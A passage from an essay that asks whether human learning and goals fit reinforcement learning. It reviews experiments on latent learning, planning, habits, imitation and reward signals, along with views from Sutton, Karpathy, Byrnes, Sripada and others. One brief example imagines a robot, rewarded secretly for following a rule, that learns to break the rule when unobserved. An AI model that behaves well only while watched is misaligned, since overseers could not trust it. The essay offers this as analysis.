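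where the sum runs over all places. Suppose a rat at a junction usually reaches the end box on the third step after turning left, and on the seventh after turning right, because it has to come back from a dead end. With γ = 0.9, M for the box is 0.9² = 0.81 for left and 0.9⁶ = 0.53 for right. While the box is empty, its reward is 0 and both turns are worth nothing, so the rat has no reason to prefer either. If it then finds food worth 5, left is immediately worth 4.05 and right 2.66. The rat has learned a single new number, and the values of turns throughout the maze change with it.

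The agent learns M from prediction errors, as in temporal-difference learning, but the errors are about where it will go, not about reward. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, gave a simulated agent of this kind 50 trials in an empty maze and then put a reward at the end of the maze. It learned the route faster than an agent that had skipped the empty trials. The simulation also explained why real rats whose unrewarded visits always ended at the future food location later learned faster than rats that experimenters had removed from wherever they happened to be. M records the agent's own movements, so visits that end at the future food location are better preparation.

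Latent learning is therefore evidence against the idea that reward drives all learning, but not against RL, because the simulated agent still used reward to choose where to go.

### Planning in the two-step task

People can plan, but that does not show how much they plan when making ordinary choices. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues devised a task in which a planner and a model-free learner respond differently to the same reward. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. On each trial they chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more symbols, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

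Suppose Nadia picks A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner would now be more likely to pick A, because A came before a win. A planner would be more likely to pick B, because the win makes the blue screen more attractive and B is the usual way to reach it. If the best symbol on each screen was worth 0.5 and the win raises the blue one to 0.7, the planner's values are:

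- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

People behaved partly like each kind of learner. A win generally made them more likely to repeat their choice between A and B, as model-free learning predicts. But the effect also depended on whether they had reached the screen by the common or the rare route, as planning predicts. The effect of reward was clear in 14 of the 17 people and the sign of planning in 10; seven showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that mixed the two kinds of value, and for the median person the best fit put 61% of the weight on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

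Brain scans suggest that the two learners may not be separate. Daw and colleagues found that activity in the lower striatum reflected predictions based on the structure of the task as well as model-free prediction errors, although they had expected only the latter. The task-based predictions had a stronger effect in people whose choices showed more planning. The brain's error signal may therefore depend on knowledge that people did not learn from reward.

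How much people rely on model-free learning varies with the circumstances, so the 61% figure does not measure it for people in general. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, cite an experiment in which people's choices came to look purely model-free when they had to hold other information in memory at the same time.

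Some of what looks model-free may also be cruder planning. After winning with A and then the top symbol, Nadia might treat "A, then top" as a single action and repeat the whole sequence. She would then return to A whether her route had been common or rare. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, adapted the task to separate the two explanations. According to an editorial by Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, the results suggest that people use both model-free learning and action sequences.

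None of this is evidence against RL in general, because the planner's values still come from reward. In the model, the planner assigns blue a higher value than pink only because blue now yields more reward.

### When the reward loses its value

Another way to detect planning is to make the reward unpleasant and see whether the animal keeps working for it. Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with illness away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training continued. Such tests deliver no food, so a rat cannot learn at the lever that pressing now has a bad result. To stop, it has to connect the lever with the food and the food with illness. Researchers usually interpret the difference as evidence that extensive training turns a planned action into a habit.

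If extra training produced habits in people, it would be good evidence for a model-free component in human action. By 2018 only one published study had found this effect. Its participants pressed keys for two snacks and then ate their fill of one. They were slower to stop pressing for that snack after three days of training than after one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training, two of them with the same snack task.

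In one of the attempts, 74 students learned to avoid mild electric shocks. A white shape on the left of a screen signaled a coming shock to the left wrist, which they could prevent by pressing a left foot pedal in time. The right side worked the same way. Some students had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. A student who had formed a habit should have kept pressing that pedal anyway, but the students with more practice were no more likely to do so.

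Thirty-three trials are very few compared with the years behind most everyday habits. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the experiment onto people's own phones. In their app, 133 people could search for gold worth real money whenever they liked. On day 3 for one group and day 10 for two others, users saw a message that their warehouse was full, which made any more gold that day worthless. Each search also cost a little, so continuing was a waste. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that searches fell by about 88% after the short training and 72–77% after the long training.

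This is some evidence that practice makes people less responsive to a change in value, though most of their behaviour still changed as soon as the gold became worthless. But when Gera and colleagues gave each person a separate score for how well they adapted, the average score did not differ between short and long training. People who seemed more model-free in the two-step task also did not show stronger habits in the app.

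The failures to induce habits are evidence against assuming that ordinary human actions soon become model-free, as well-trained rats' lever presses seem to. They are not evidence against Collins's habit model, which gives habit most of its influence when memory is overloaded, because de Wit's students had only three signals to remember. RL in general can easily explain why a person stops pressing for a snack when full, since a planning agent whose food reward falls with its hunger would do the same.

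### Following wrong advice and copying needless steps

In the maze and the two-step task, learners explore for themselves, but people also learn from each other. *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (Bradley Doll and colleagues, 2009) tested how people choose when advice conflicts with their experience. Volunteers repeatedly chose between symbols that paid off with different probabilities. Beforehand, the experimenters had falsely told them that one symbol was the best, or the worst. The advice continued to influence the volunteers' choices even though their own results contradicted it.

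Doll and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that the striatum might learn the true payoffs, but other brain regions override it at the moment of choice. The second was that the advice might distort learning itself, giving more weight to results that agree with it and less to those that disagree. The model that best fitted the choices supported the second explanation.

An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the recommended symbol pays 1 on 40% of trials and its rival pays 1 on 60%. An ordinary learner's values settle around 0.4 and 0.6, so it comes to prefer the rival. Now let the learning rate for the recommended symbol double after a win and halve after a loss. Its value stops rising on average when the upward and downward corrections balance:

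0.4 × 2α × (1 − V) = 0.6 × ½α × V

This gives V ≈ 0.73, higher than the other symbol's 0.6. The learner keeps updating from prediction errors, but no amount of experience leads it to the better symbol.

In an experiment on imitation, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to use a stick to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstration began with a useless step, poking the stick into a hole in the top. Both species copied this step when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, they could see that the stick never reached the reward through that hole. The chimpanzees then mostly skipped the step, while the children mostly still copied it.

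The children had never been rewarded for poking the top of the box, so past reward for that action cannot explain why they did it. An RL theorist could explain the copying in several other ways. The children may have assumed that an adult who does something odd has a reason, which would be a sensible inference for a planner with an imperfect model of how boxes work. They may have wanted to please the adult or to do as others do, in which case the copying was rewarding in itself. Or they may have been rewarded for trusting adults so often that it had become a general policy.

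These replies are plausible, but they change what RL explains. The second half of the test for mixed systems proposed earlier keeps the reward the same and changes what a person has watched or heard. Both experiments do roughly this, and behaviour changes. An RL agent can treat advice and demonstrations as part of its situation, as a language model does with a user's instructions. But to predict that a child would poke the top of the box, an observer would need to know what the child had just seen as well as the reward function.

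### Sutton and Karpathy on how people learn

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two AI researchers who disagree about how much of human learning is RL. In the interview titled *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that people and other animals learn mainly from experience, by trying things and predicting what will happen. He denied that imitation is one of the basic processes of animal learning. When Patel suggested that children begin by imitating, Sutton replied that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no examples to follow. He said a baby may want to make the sound its mother makes, but nobody can show it which muscles to move. He considers formal schooling an exception and thinks no one should base a theory on it.

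Patel answered by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat safely, and no one could work them all out alone. Each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps make small improvements. Sutton accepted this account but called such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He thinks that understanding a squirrel would bring us very close to understanding human intelligence.

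Sutton's point about muscles is a good one, because a child who watches an expert gets a target but still has to find the movements that reach it. The choice of target matters too. A child in the Arctic and one in a Peruvian fishing village may practise by trial and error equally often and learn quite different skills because they watch different people. Whether imitation is a "small thing" depends on whether we are explaining how people acquire a skill or which skills they acquire. Sutton also includes prediction among his basic processes, so even on his account, animals learn a lot that doesn't depend on reward, as latent learning suggests.

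Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, took nearly the opposite view in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*. He thinks humans "don't really use RL", except for simple, motor-like tasks such as throwing a ball through a hoop. In his view, much of what looks like learning in animals is maturation, in which the brain develops as evolution shaped it to. His example is a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error.

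Patel objected that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. He suggested that evolution mostly supplies the means of learning, and Karpathy agreed that what it encodes must include learning algorithms. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that evolution does supply a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, using remarkably little data. The zebra example supports his view, but it tells us little about how people learn to solve problems. A human baby takes about a year to walk, and people don't learn algebra just by growing up.

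### How people review their own work

Karpathy's stronger argument is about credit assignment. He describes an AI system that makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem, three of which reach the right answer. RL then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because RL grades a long piece of work by one final result. He says people would never make hundreds of attempts, and that when they find a solution, they review it to work out which parts they did well and which they did badly.

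The algorithm is less crude over many attempts than it looks in a single one. A common version subtracts the average score, so with three successes in a hundred attempts, each success counts +0.97 and each failure −0.03. A pointless detour that appears in one of the successes and 32 of the failures gets a total of 0.97 − 0.96 = 0.01, so it is hardly strengthened. A useful step that appears in all three successes and ten of the failures gets 2.91 − 0.30 = 2.61. The method can find the useful step, but only by comparing many attempts. Someone who starts one business in ten years cannot make this comparison and must learn in some other way, as Patel pointed out with a similar example.

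Karpathy is therefore right that people do not learn to solve problems the way this algorithm does. But this is only one kind of RL algorithm, which grades a whole attempt by its final score. Temporal-difference learning gives each step its own error, and a model-based agent could use its model to judge which steps mattered. In RL terms, a person's review of an attempt is a clever form of credit assignment. This also affects Turner's argument, because his pizza example assumes that reward strengthens the thoughts that happened to come before it. If people instead credit the thoughts they judge responsible, what they learn from reward depends partly on what they already believe.

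Mowshowitz thinks people use RL for intellectual tasks, though more cleverly than "pure RL", since they can choose what experiences to learn from. His evidence is that this view seems to help him predict people, including himself. That is weak evidence, because a loose enough notion of reward fits almost any behaviour. Karpathy's claim also rests more on intuition than on experiments, although Collins's finding that RL added little in her picture task supports it.

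### What an RL agent can contain

After his interview with Sutton, Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and RL are not really opposites, because imitation is itself a very short form of RL. A language model guesses the next word of a human text, and its "reward" is higher the better it predicted the true one. There is some mathematical truth in this. Suppose a learner samples a word and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the true word w, and 0 otherwise. Its average policy-gradient update is

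π(w) ∇log π(w)

where π(w) is the probability it gave to the true word. Ordinary imitation training uses ∇log π(w) alone. The direction is the same, but the reward learner's average step is smaller by a factor of π(w). If it gives the true word a probability of one in a thousand, it learns a thousand times more slowly, because it almost never makes the right guess. A child who watches a seal hunt has a similar head start over one who has to experiment.

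Patel's other suggestion fits the evidence better. He proposes that RL is an outer loop that gives an animal an incentive to learn about its surroundings, while a separate system does most of the learning by observing them. On his view, evolution has produced an RL agent that can imitate when imitation is useful. He adds that no machine-learning method describes human learning perfectly, since people neither predict the next word of their culture nor pursue a well-defined score.

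An agent of this kind could learn a maze without food, plan in the two-step task and stop pressing for a snack when full. These findings show that humans are not purely model-free, but they are compatible with RL in the broader sense. The agent could also follow advice, copy its elders and review its own work. But the more it learns in these ways, the harder it is to predict its behaviour from its reward function, so instruction and imitation count against using reward alone to explain human behaviour.

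Evidence against RL itself would have to show that people's goals, and not only their methods, can come from something other than reward. The experiments on advice and copying do not show this, because the volunteers still wanted to win and the children still wanted what was in the box.

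## Where human goals come from

The designer of the can-collecting robot decided that a can was worth +1, but nobody assigned rewards for people. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) point out that the natural world doesn't supply them either. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain through the ordinary senses, just as the apple's colour does, and the brain has to work out what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

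The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) notes in *Evidentialism about Reward* that in standard RL, reward both teaches the agent and defines what the agent is trying to achieve. Whatever plays the part of reward in people may have to do both. A teaching signal should be simple enough for evolution to build in, like a response to the taste of sugar. But few people live for sugar, and an aim should be something people could plausibly live for.

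### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes looks for the reward function in innate drives, the oldest kind of motive. *Two subsystems* (2026), part of his series on brain-like AI, divides the brain into what he calls the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its adjustable connections start out random, so it produces nothing useful until experience shapes it. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds rules that evolution wrote into the genome. Under one such rule, when the body runs short of food, the Steering Subsystem creates a feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility and growth.

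On this account, a squirrel and a person have roughly similar learning algorithms but different rewards. A squirrel's brainstem might reward it for burying nuts in autumn, and a person's for gaining social status. Byrnes admits this is oversimplified. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a similar account of the two subsystems and adds that even the steering regions can change a little with experience.

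The genome cannot easily attach a reward to something the cortex has learned, because the visual cortex forms its own categories and the genome cannot specify in advance which cells will come to respond to a swooping bird. Byrnes thinks this is why the Steering Subsystem has its own senses. In mice, a separate visual circuit detects an expanding dark shape overhead and makes the animal run. Similar circuits can respond to sweetness or a scream, but they cannot detect debt. If someone wants to get out of debt, the Learning Subsystem must have supplied the concept, and innate drives must somehow have made the goal attractive. Byrnes therefore distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals.

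He also claims that every human desire, including the desires for friendship and justice, comes directly or indirectly from innate drives. His *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives several reasons. MuZero, a game-playing RL program, would act at random forever if its reward were always 0, and would never start fighting for justice. A cortex that only predicted sensory input would learn what is the case, but that wouldn't tell it what ought to be. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression.

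The evidence from rodent cells is the best of these reasons. The comparison with MuZero holds only if the brain is the same kind of algorithm, which is what critics dispute. The point about "ought" concerns logic, whereas the origin of a motive is a question about causes. Genes could in principle build a motive into the cortex. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think the cortex has much innate structure. If they are right, some human goals might arise without a drive in the brainstem or a history of reward.

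### Approval as a reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes proposes a drive he calls Approval Reward, which could lead to pride, conformity and a sense of justice. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If Ana is talking to Zoe, Ana's brain produces a positive reward when Zoe seems pleased and a negative one when Zoe seems unhappy. Ana comes to want Zoe to like her and what she is doing. The drive then spreads to similar situations, including those in which Ana only imagines what Zoe would think. Byrnes believes it probably produces reward signals thousands of times a day in most people.

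Suppose Ana's friends admire honesty, and a shop gives her too much change. If she returns it, she may picture her friends' approval and feel proud, although none of them is there. Approval Reward can have this effect because it responds to her thoughts, which she cannot hide from her own brain. An ordinary reward would not have this effect. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever he noticed a robot following a rule, Byrnes would expect the robot to learn to want the engineer to notice, and to break the rule when he wasn't looking.

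Byrnes uses the same drive to explain long-term plans. An 18-year-old who hopes to be a doctor in 15 years may take a chemistry class now. She has never been a doctor, so no past reward from being one can have taught her to do this. Discounting would also make the future reward negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a reward 15 years away counts about 10⁻²⁴ as much as an immediate one. Byrnes proposes that the plan is rewarding now, because the student feels proud when she tells her friends about it or imagines telling them. If so, the brain would not need a signal that links a choice to a reward years later, and the dopamine experiments on mice gave no evidence of such a signal.

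However, a planner who simply wanted to be a doctor would take the class too. Byrnes says that sociopaths, who he thinks arguably lack Approval Reward, can be more willing than most people to act on plans that nobody admires. So approval is probably not the only thing that can sustain a long-term plan. The cells that would produce Approval Reward are also still hypothetical.

People may not need innate mechanisms specifically for conformity. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes criticises the theory that people inherit mechanisms specialised for handling rules, and offers an alternative based on cultural evolution. This criticism applies less to Byrnes's proposal than to some others, because the drive he proposes is for approval in general, and people learn the rules from their culture.

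### Reward as the reduction of a need

Theories of hunger and thirst can say more exactly what the reward is. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that a body has to keep quantities such as temperature and blood glucose near certain levels, called setpoints. Write hᵢ for the present level of quantity i and h*ᵢ for its setpoint. The animal's overall drive D in bodily state H is

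D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where n and m are constants that fix how steeply drive rises with the deficits. If an outcome changes the bodily state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Take n = 4 and m = 2, and suppose an animal drinks 2 units of water.

| State before drinking | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units short of water | 25 | 9 | 16 |
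| 2 units short of water | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| No deficit | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 5 units short of water and 5 short of food | 35.4 | 26.6 | 8.8 |

The same drink is worth most to a very thirsty animal and is unpleasant to one that has had enough. Hunger also makes the drink worth less to a thirsty animal, which fits experiments in which one need suppressed interest in satisfying another.

This theory avoids a circularity that Keramati and Gutkin find in older ones, in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. Physiologists can measure a water deficit without watching what the animal chooses, so the theory restricts the reward function in advance and can turn out to be wrong.

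Keramati and Gutkin also proved that seeking this reward keeps the body stable. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive after each step. For any path that ends at the setpoint,

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the drives that follow as low as possible, especially the earliest. If γ were 1, the second term would vanish, and every route back to the setpoint would earn the same reward, even one that nearly killed the animal. Under this theory, animals therefore have a reason to discount the future.

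A drink takes time to reach the blood, but dopamine cells respond at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate a drink's benefit. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected that key and added a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in another. Only the animals that could taste the water started pecking the yellow key. The estimate can be wrong, as when an animal works for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories.

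The theory applies only to rewards that correspond to something the body regulates. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a key challenge.

### Goals as targets

Juechems and Summerfield try to extend it by adding new setpoints. They suggest that people learn targets for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status, and that the brain treats them much as it treats a target for water. Reward is then progress. If δ is the distance between a person's present state and the desired one, the reward for a step is

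R = δ(before) − δ(after)

Juechems and Summerfield give the example of a school student choosing a career. A model-based RL agent would in principle have to compare an impossibly large number of futures. The student instead decides to become a lawyer and does whatever brings her closer to that, such as studying for her exams. They also cite evidence that some taxi drivers work until they have earned a fixed amount and then go home, even on days when customers are plentiful. A driver who wanted the most money for the fewest hours would work longer on those days.

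In *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues tested the idea by having people fill a virtual zoo with lions and elephants while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Pay depended on whichever animal the zoo had fewer of. Someone with two lions and six elephants earned 2 units, so one more lion would raise their pay immediately, but three more elephants would not. People's choices depended about equally on how many animals were on offer and on which kind they were short of. Activity in one frontal region tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals, and activity in another tracked the imbalance itself.

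People and their brains can evidently keep track of a target they learned about minutes earlier. But the payment rule made balance profitable, so someone who cared only about money would also have kept the numbers even. Juechems and Summerfield accept that converting the animals into money limits what the experiment can show.

De Font-Reaulx attributes the same general view to a 2023 paper by Molinaro and Collins. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* reports results that fit this view. People can decide that a new, meaningless outcome counts as success and then learn from it, which involves some of the same deep brain circuits as learning from food or money. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* goes further and treats a goal as a preference about how one's experience unfolds over time, so pursuing a total reward is only one possible goal. It argues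 that even if some reward function could reproduce every goal, the function might not explain why anyone pursued that goal.

### Where the targets come from

The student's wish to become a lawyer also needs an explanation. De Font-Reaulx argues that people seem to acquire new ultimate goals by learning, and that learning needs some standard of success. If that standard is another acquired goal, it needs an explanation too, and so on without end. He also objects that a wish to prove a famous conjecture about prime numbers works very differently in the mind from a taste for calories, so one notion of reward may not cover both.

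*On the origin of the reward function*, a 2025 review, describes two ways people could acquire ends without such a regress. They can come to treat something neutral as an end in itself because it accompanies something innately rewarding, and this can also happen when they watch someone else. They can also work out what another person is pursuing and adopt that aim. The review considers spoken instruction as a possible third way. Association can start from innate rewards, and copying needs only someone to copy, so neither requires the learner to have an ultimate goal already. The regress therefore threatens the goal-based view only if people acquire every goal by judging how well it serves an earlier one.

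If people do adopt goals by copying, some human goals come from something other than reward, like those of the second robot described earlier, which copied its companions' goals. Byrnes could reply that approval rewards the copying. A boy who takes up skateboarding because older boys admire it might be seeking their admiration. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to find people who adopt a goal that nobody whose opinion they value would approve of. Such people would be hard to identify because Approval Reward also responds to imagined approval, so Byrnes's explanation is hard to test.

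### A fixed reward function and moral responsibility

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, thinks people are plausibly RL agents. He has defended a theory that others call valuationism. According to de Font-Reaulx's summary, the theory holds that the mind contains simple representations of expected value that steer behaviour and do not depend on concepts. For example, a person might feel drawn to one of two jobs before being able to say why. Sripada applies RL to attention, self-control and deliberation as well as to buying things and moving the body. A common scale of value would let a person weigh an evening's company against a meal, whereas separate reward signals would not settle the comparison.

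In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, presented at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* in May 2026, Sripada argues that this picture limits moral responsibility. He imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. The agent might end up with grapes by accident, or because it did not know which action led to cheese. But if it knew what its actions would bring and made no mistakes, it could only choose cheese. Learning could not change this, because the reward function determines what counts as successful learning. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose reward function favours cruelty over kindness. It cannot knowingly and competently choose kindness, and it cannot learn a better reward function, so Sripada concludes that nobody can truly hold it responsible for its cruelty.

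Sripada rejects several ways an RL agent might overcome the limits of a fixed reward function. Randomness would make the agent unpredictable but would not give it better aims. A higher-level reward function that selected the lower one would itself be fixed in advance. Telling the agent to "do whatever morality requires" would help only if it had started with that aim, and it might have started with "do whatever your selfish interests require". Sripada also rejects a comparison between reward functions and the initial beliefs of a Bayesian reasoner, which matter less as evidence accumulates. He argues that beliefs correspond to an RL agent's learned values, while its reward function corresponds to the unchanging standard of accuracy by which the reasoner's beliefs improve.

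Sripada intends the argument to work without assuming that the distant past and the laws of nature determine our actions, or that we are responsible for an action only if we are responsible for the desires behind it. Other sceptics about responsibility use these premises. He also describes how human rewards become attached to new things. For example, a child in Detroit innately enjoys being with his father and friends and watching displays of athleticism. He becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, a football team, and from then on finds the team's wins rewarding in themselves. Biology fixes only the basis for such attachments, so the same child might have loved a different team if he had grown up in another city.

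This weakens the comparison with cheese and grapes. If the same innate basis can lead to cruelty or kindness depending on upbringing, biology does not determine which a person will pursue. Sripada could reply that people do not choose their upbringing either, but he would then rely on the kind of premise he wanted to avoid. He could instead argue that some people's innate basis leaves no route to kindness, but that would excuse only those people. He does not claim to have shown that people lack responsibility, since he considers it an open question whether humans are RL agents.

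### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx thinks that neither innate drives nor acquired goals are what people ultimately pursue. He makes two objections to the view that reward is an innate signal for things such as food, sex and injury. It seems to turn science and love into mere means of producing such signals. It also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button to produce these signals, yet people regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem and can resist it when they reflect.

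These objections apply to a theory in which the innate signal both trains people and is what they aim for. In Byrnes's account it only trains them, because he separates drives from explicit goals. Turner similarly argues that reward can strengthen a concern for something else without becoming the aim. For example, a scientist could be curious because of innate rewards and still want to know the answer for its own sake.

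De Font-Reaulx separates the two jobs differently. He proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. He compares this with sight. Signals from the retina help the brain judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the retina.

Suppose Lena tries the soup at a new café and thinks it equally likely that the soup is good for her or not. She enjoys soup that is good for her 80% of the time and soup that isn't 20% of the time. If she enjoys this one, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is good for her from 0.5 to 0.8. But if she knows that the cook adds a flavouring that makes any soup delicious, her enjoyment is equally likely either way, so the probability should stay at 0.5. A simple temporal-difference learner with a learning rate of 0.3 would raise the soup's value from 0.5 to 0.65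 in both cases, because it has no way to discount a reward based on its source. Researchers could test which model better describes people by telling only some volunteers about the flavouring and comparing how much each group's liking for the soup grew.

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. The person's estimate of its value has changed even though they haven't tasted it again. A model-based RL agent could do the same by predicting weight gain, so this example alone does not favour his theory.

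He expresses the theory as an RL problem in which a hidden parameter sets the basic value of each step and the agent receives only observations that depend on that parameter. Standard RL is the special case in which the observed reward is also the target. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can still find the right values if the signal is correct on average, but it fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if the target is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar. Keramati and Gutkin's proof has the same weakness, because it holds only if taste gives an unbiased estimate of what food does for the body.

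Basic value is the hardest thing to explain. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible. Kurt's beliefs about holiness can explain what he does even if holiness does not exist, but the comparison with sight requires more. An optical illusion can mislead someone about a tree's distance because the tree really is at some distance. If nothing in the world made Kurt's estimates right or wrong, it is unclear what could mislead him. For thirst, the body's actual water deficit could make estimates right or wrong. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what would do so for friendship and justice.

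### Children's success and the fear of death

Christiano doubted that learning from built-in rewards could explain why people want their children to succeed or why they fear death. All these accounts can be tested against those two examples.

The homeostatic theory does not explain parents' wishes for their children. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that parents may sacrifice their own bodily stability for their young. Byrnes has a better starting point in the rodent cells that control parenting, but the brainstem cannot recognise achievements such as a law degree. Sripada's attachment process could explain how parents come to care about them. A baby's smiles and touch might be innately rewarding, the parent might become attached to that particular child, and news of the child's exam results might then be rewarding too. The same process could work for an adopted child.

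A harder case is a parent who buys life insurance, because the money will arrive when the parent is dead and can receive no reward. This is a serious problem for the idea that parents pursue their own future reward, but not for the idea that reward shaped what they care about. On Turner's account, past rewards could have made the parent care about the child, and a parent who cares about the child has reason to plan for the years after their own death. Byrnes could add that the parent feels proud when signing the policy.

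Juechems and Summerfield could call the child's success a setpoint, which describes the parent's behaviour but does not explain why so many parents share that setpoint. De Font-Reaulx could say that a parent's joy is evidence of how much the child's happiness matters. This explains why a parent would rather hear the truth about a child in trouble than comforting lies, since lies would produce the joy without the thing it is evidence for. He would still need to explain why children produce such strong signals, and innate drives are the obvious candidate.

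Fear of death is a problem for any theory of learning by trial and error, because an agent that dies can't learn from dying. Keramati and Gutkin offer a partial solution. In a simulation, an agent started 30 units from its setpoint and could move one unit in either direction at each step. It chose at random at first, so a long run of steps away from the setpoint was unlikely, and each step away punished it by increasing its drive. Over a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. An agent can therefore learn to avoid a lethal state it has never visited, as long as its condition worsens gradually on the way there.

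A cliff gives no warning, but Byrnes can explain why people avoid it by appealing to innate reactions such as the fear of heights, which he places in the Steering Subsystem. This doesn't explain why someone in good health lies awake thinking about dying, which requires a concept of death and the ability to imagine the future. A model-based agent could have both, and would have a reason to avoid death because it ends all future reward. If each year brings a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95 per year, an endless future is worth 20, and death reduces that to 0. This account predicts that people who expect little from the future should fear death less, which researchers could test. It explains why people avoid death better than why they dread it. The dread may get its strength from the innate fears.

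Christiano's examples therefore do not refute the theory that human goals grow out of built-in rewards. But the replies to them rely on attachment, concepts and foresight as well as reward, which brings them close to the theory he found more solid, that RL works alongside other processes. The replies are also easy to make. Byrnes thinks the human reward function contains dozens of innate drives, and a theorist who can add another for every unexplained motive can explain anything, much as a reward for eating crisps explained Maria's lunches. Researchers can guard against this by finding the cells behind a drive, such as the drive to care for young, and switching them on or off to see whether the animal's behaviour changes.

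## Experiments in which reward and motivation come apart

Most of these theories assume that people are motivated by things that have rewarded them before, or by things connected with those rewards. Researchers have tested this assumption and reported that animals can come to want something they have only ever found unpleasant, and that people sometimes do less of an activity after being rewarded for it.

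### Wanting, liking and learning

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson divide reward into three parts. "Liking" is the pleasure of something, such as a sweet taste. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull that makes an animal notice a thing or a cue for it, approach it and work for it. Learning connects the cue with the outcome. The quotation marks distinguish "wanting" from ordinary wanting, in which someone has a goal in mind and expects to value it. The smell of a bakery can briefly trigger "wanting" in someone who doesn't intend to eat.

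In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson attribute "wanting" to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and "liking" to smaller, more fragile ones that don't depend on it. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they had also denied that dopamine is responsible for learning to predict reward. This is hard to maintain now that researchers have produced learning by activating dopamine cells, but dopamine could contribute to both learning and motivation.

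Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after a sweet taste, and they gape and shake their heads after a disgusting one. Researchers use these reactions to measure "liking" separately from effort. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that had learned that a cue meant sugar. After an injection of amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, the rats pressed a lever for sugar more vigorously, but only while the cue was present. The increase appeared the first time they encountered the cue after the injection, before they could have learned that sugar had improved. Activating dopamine in such ways did not increase their "liking" for sugar.

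### A cue for disgusting salt

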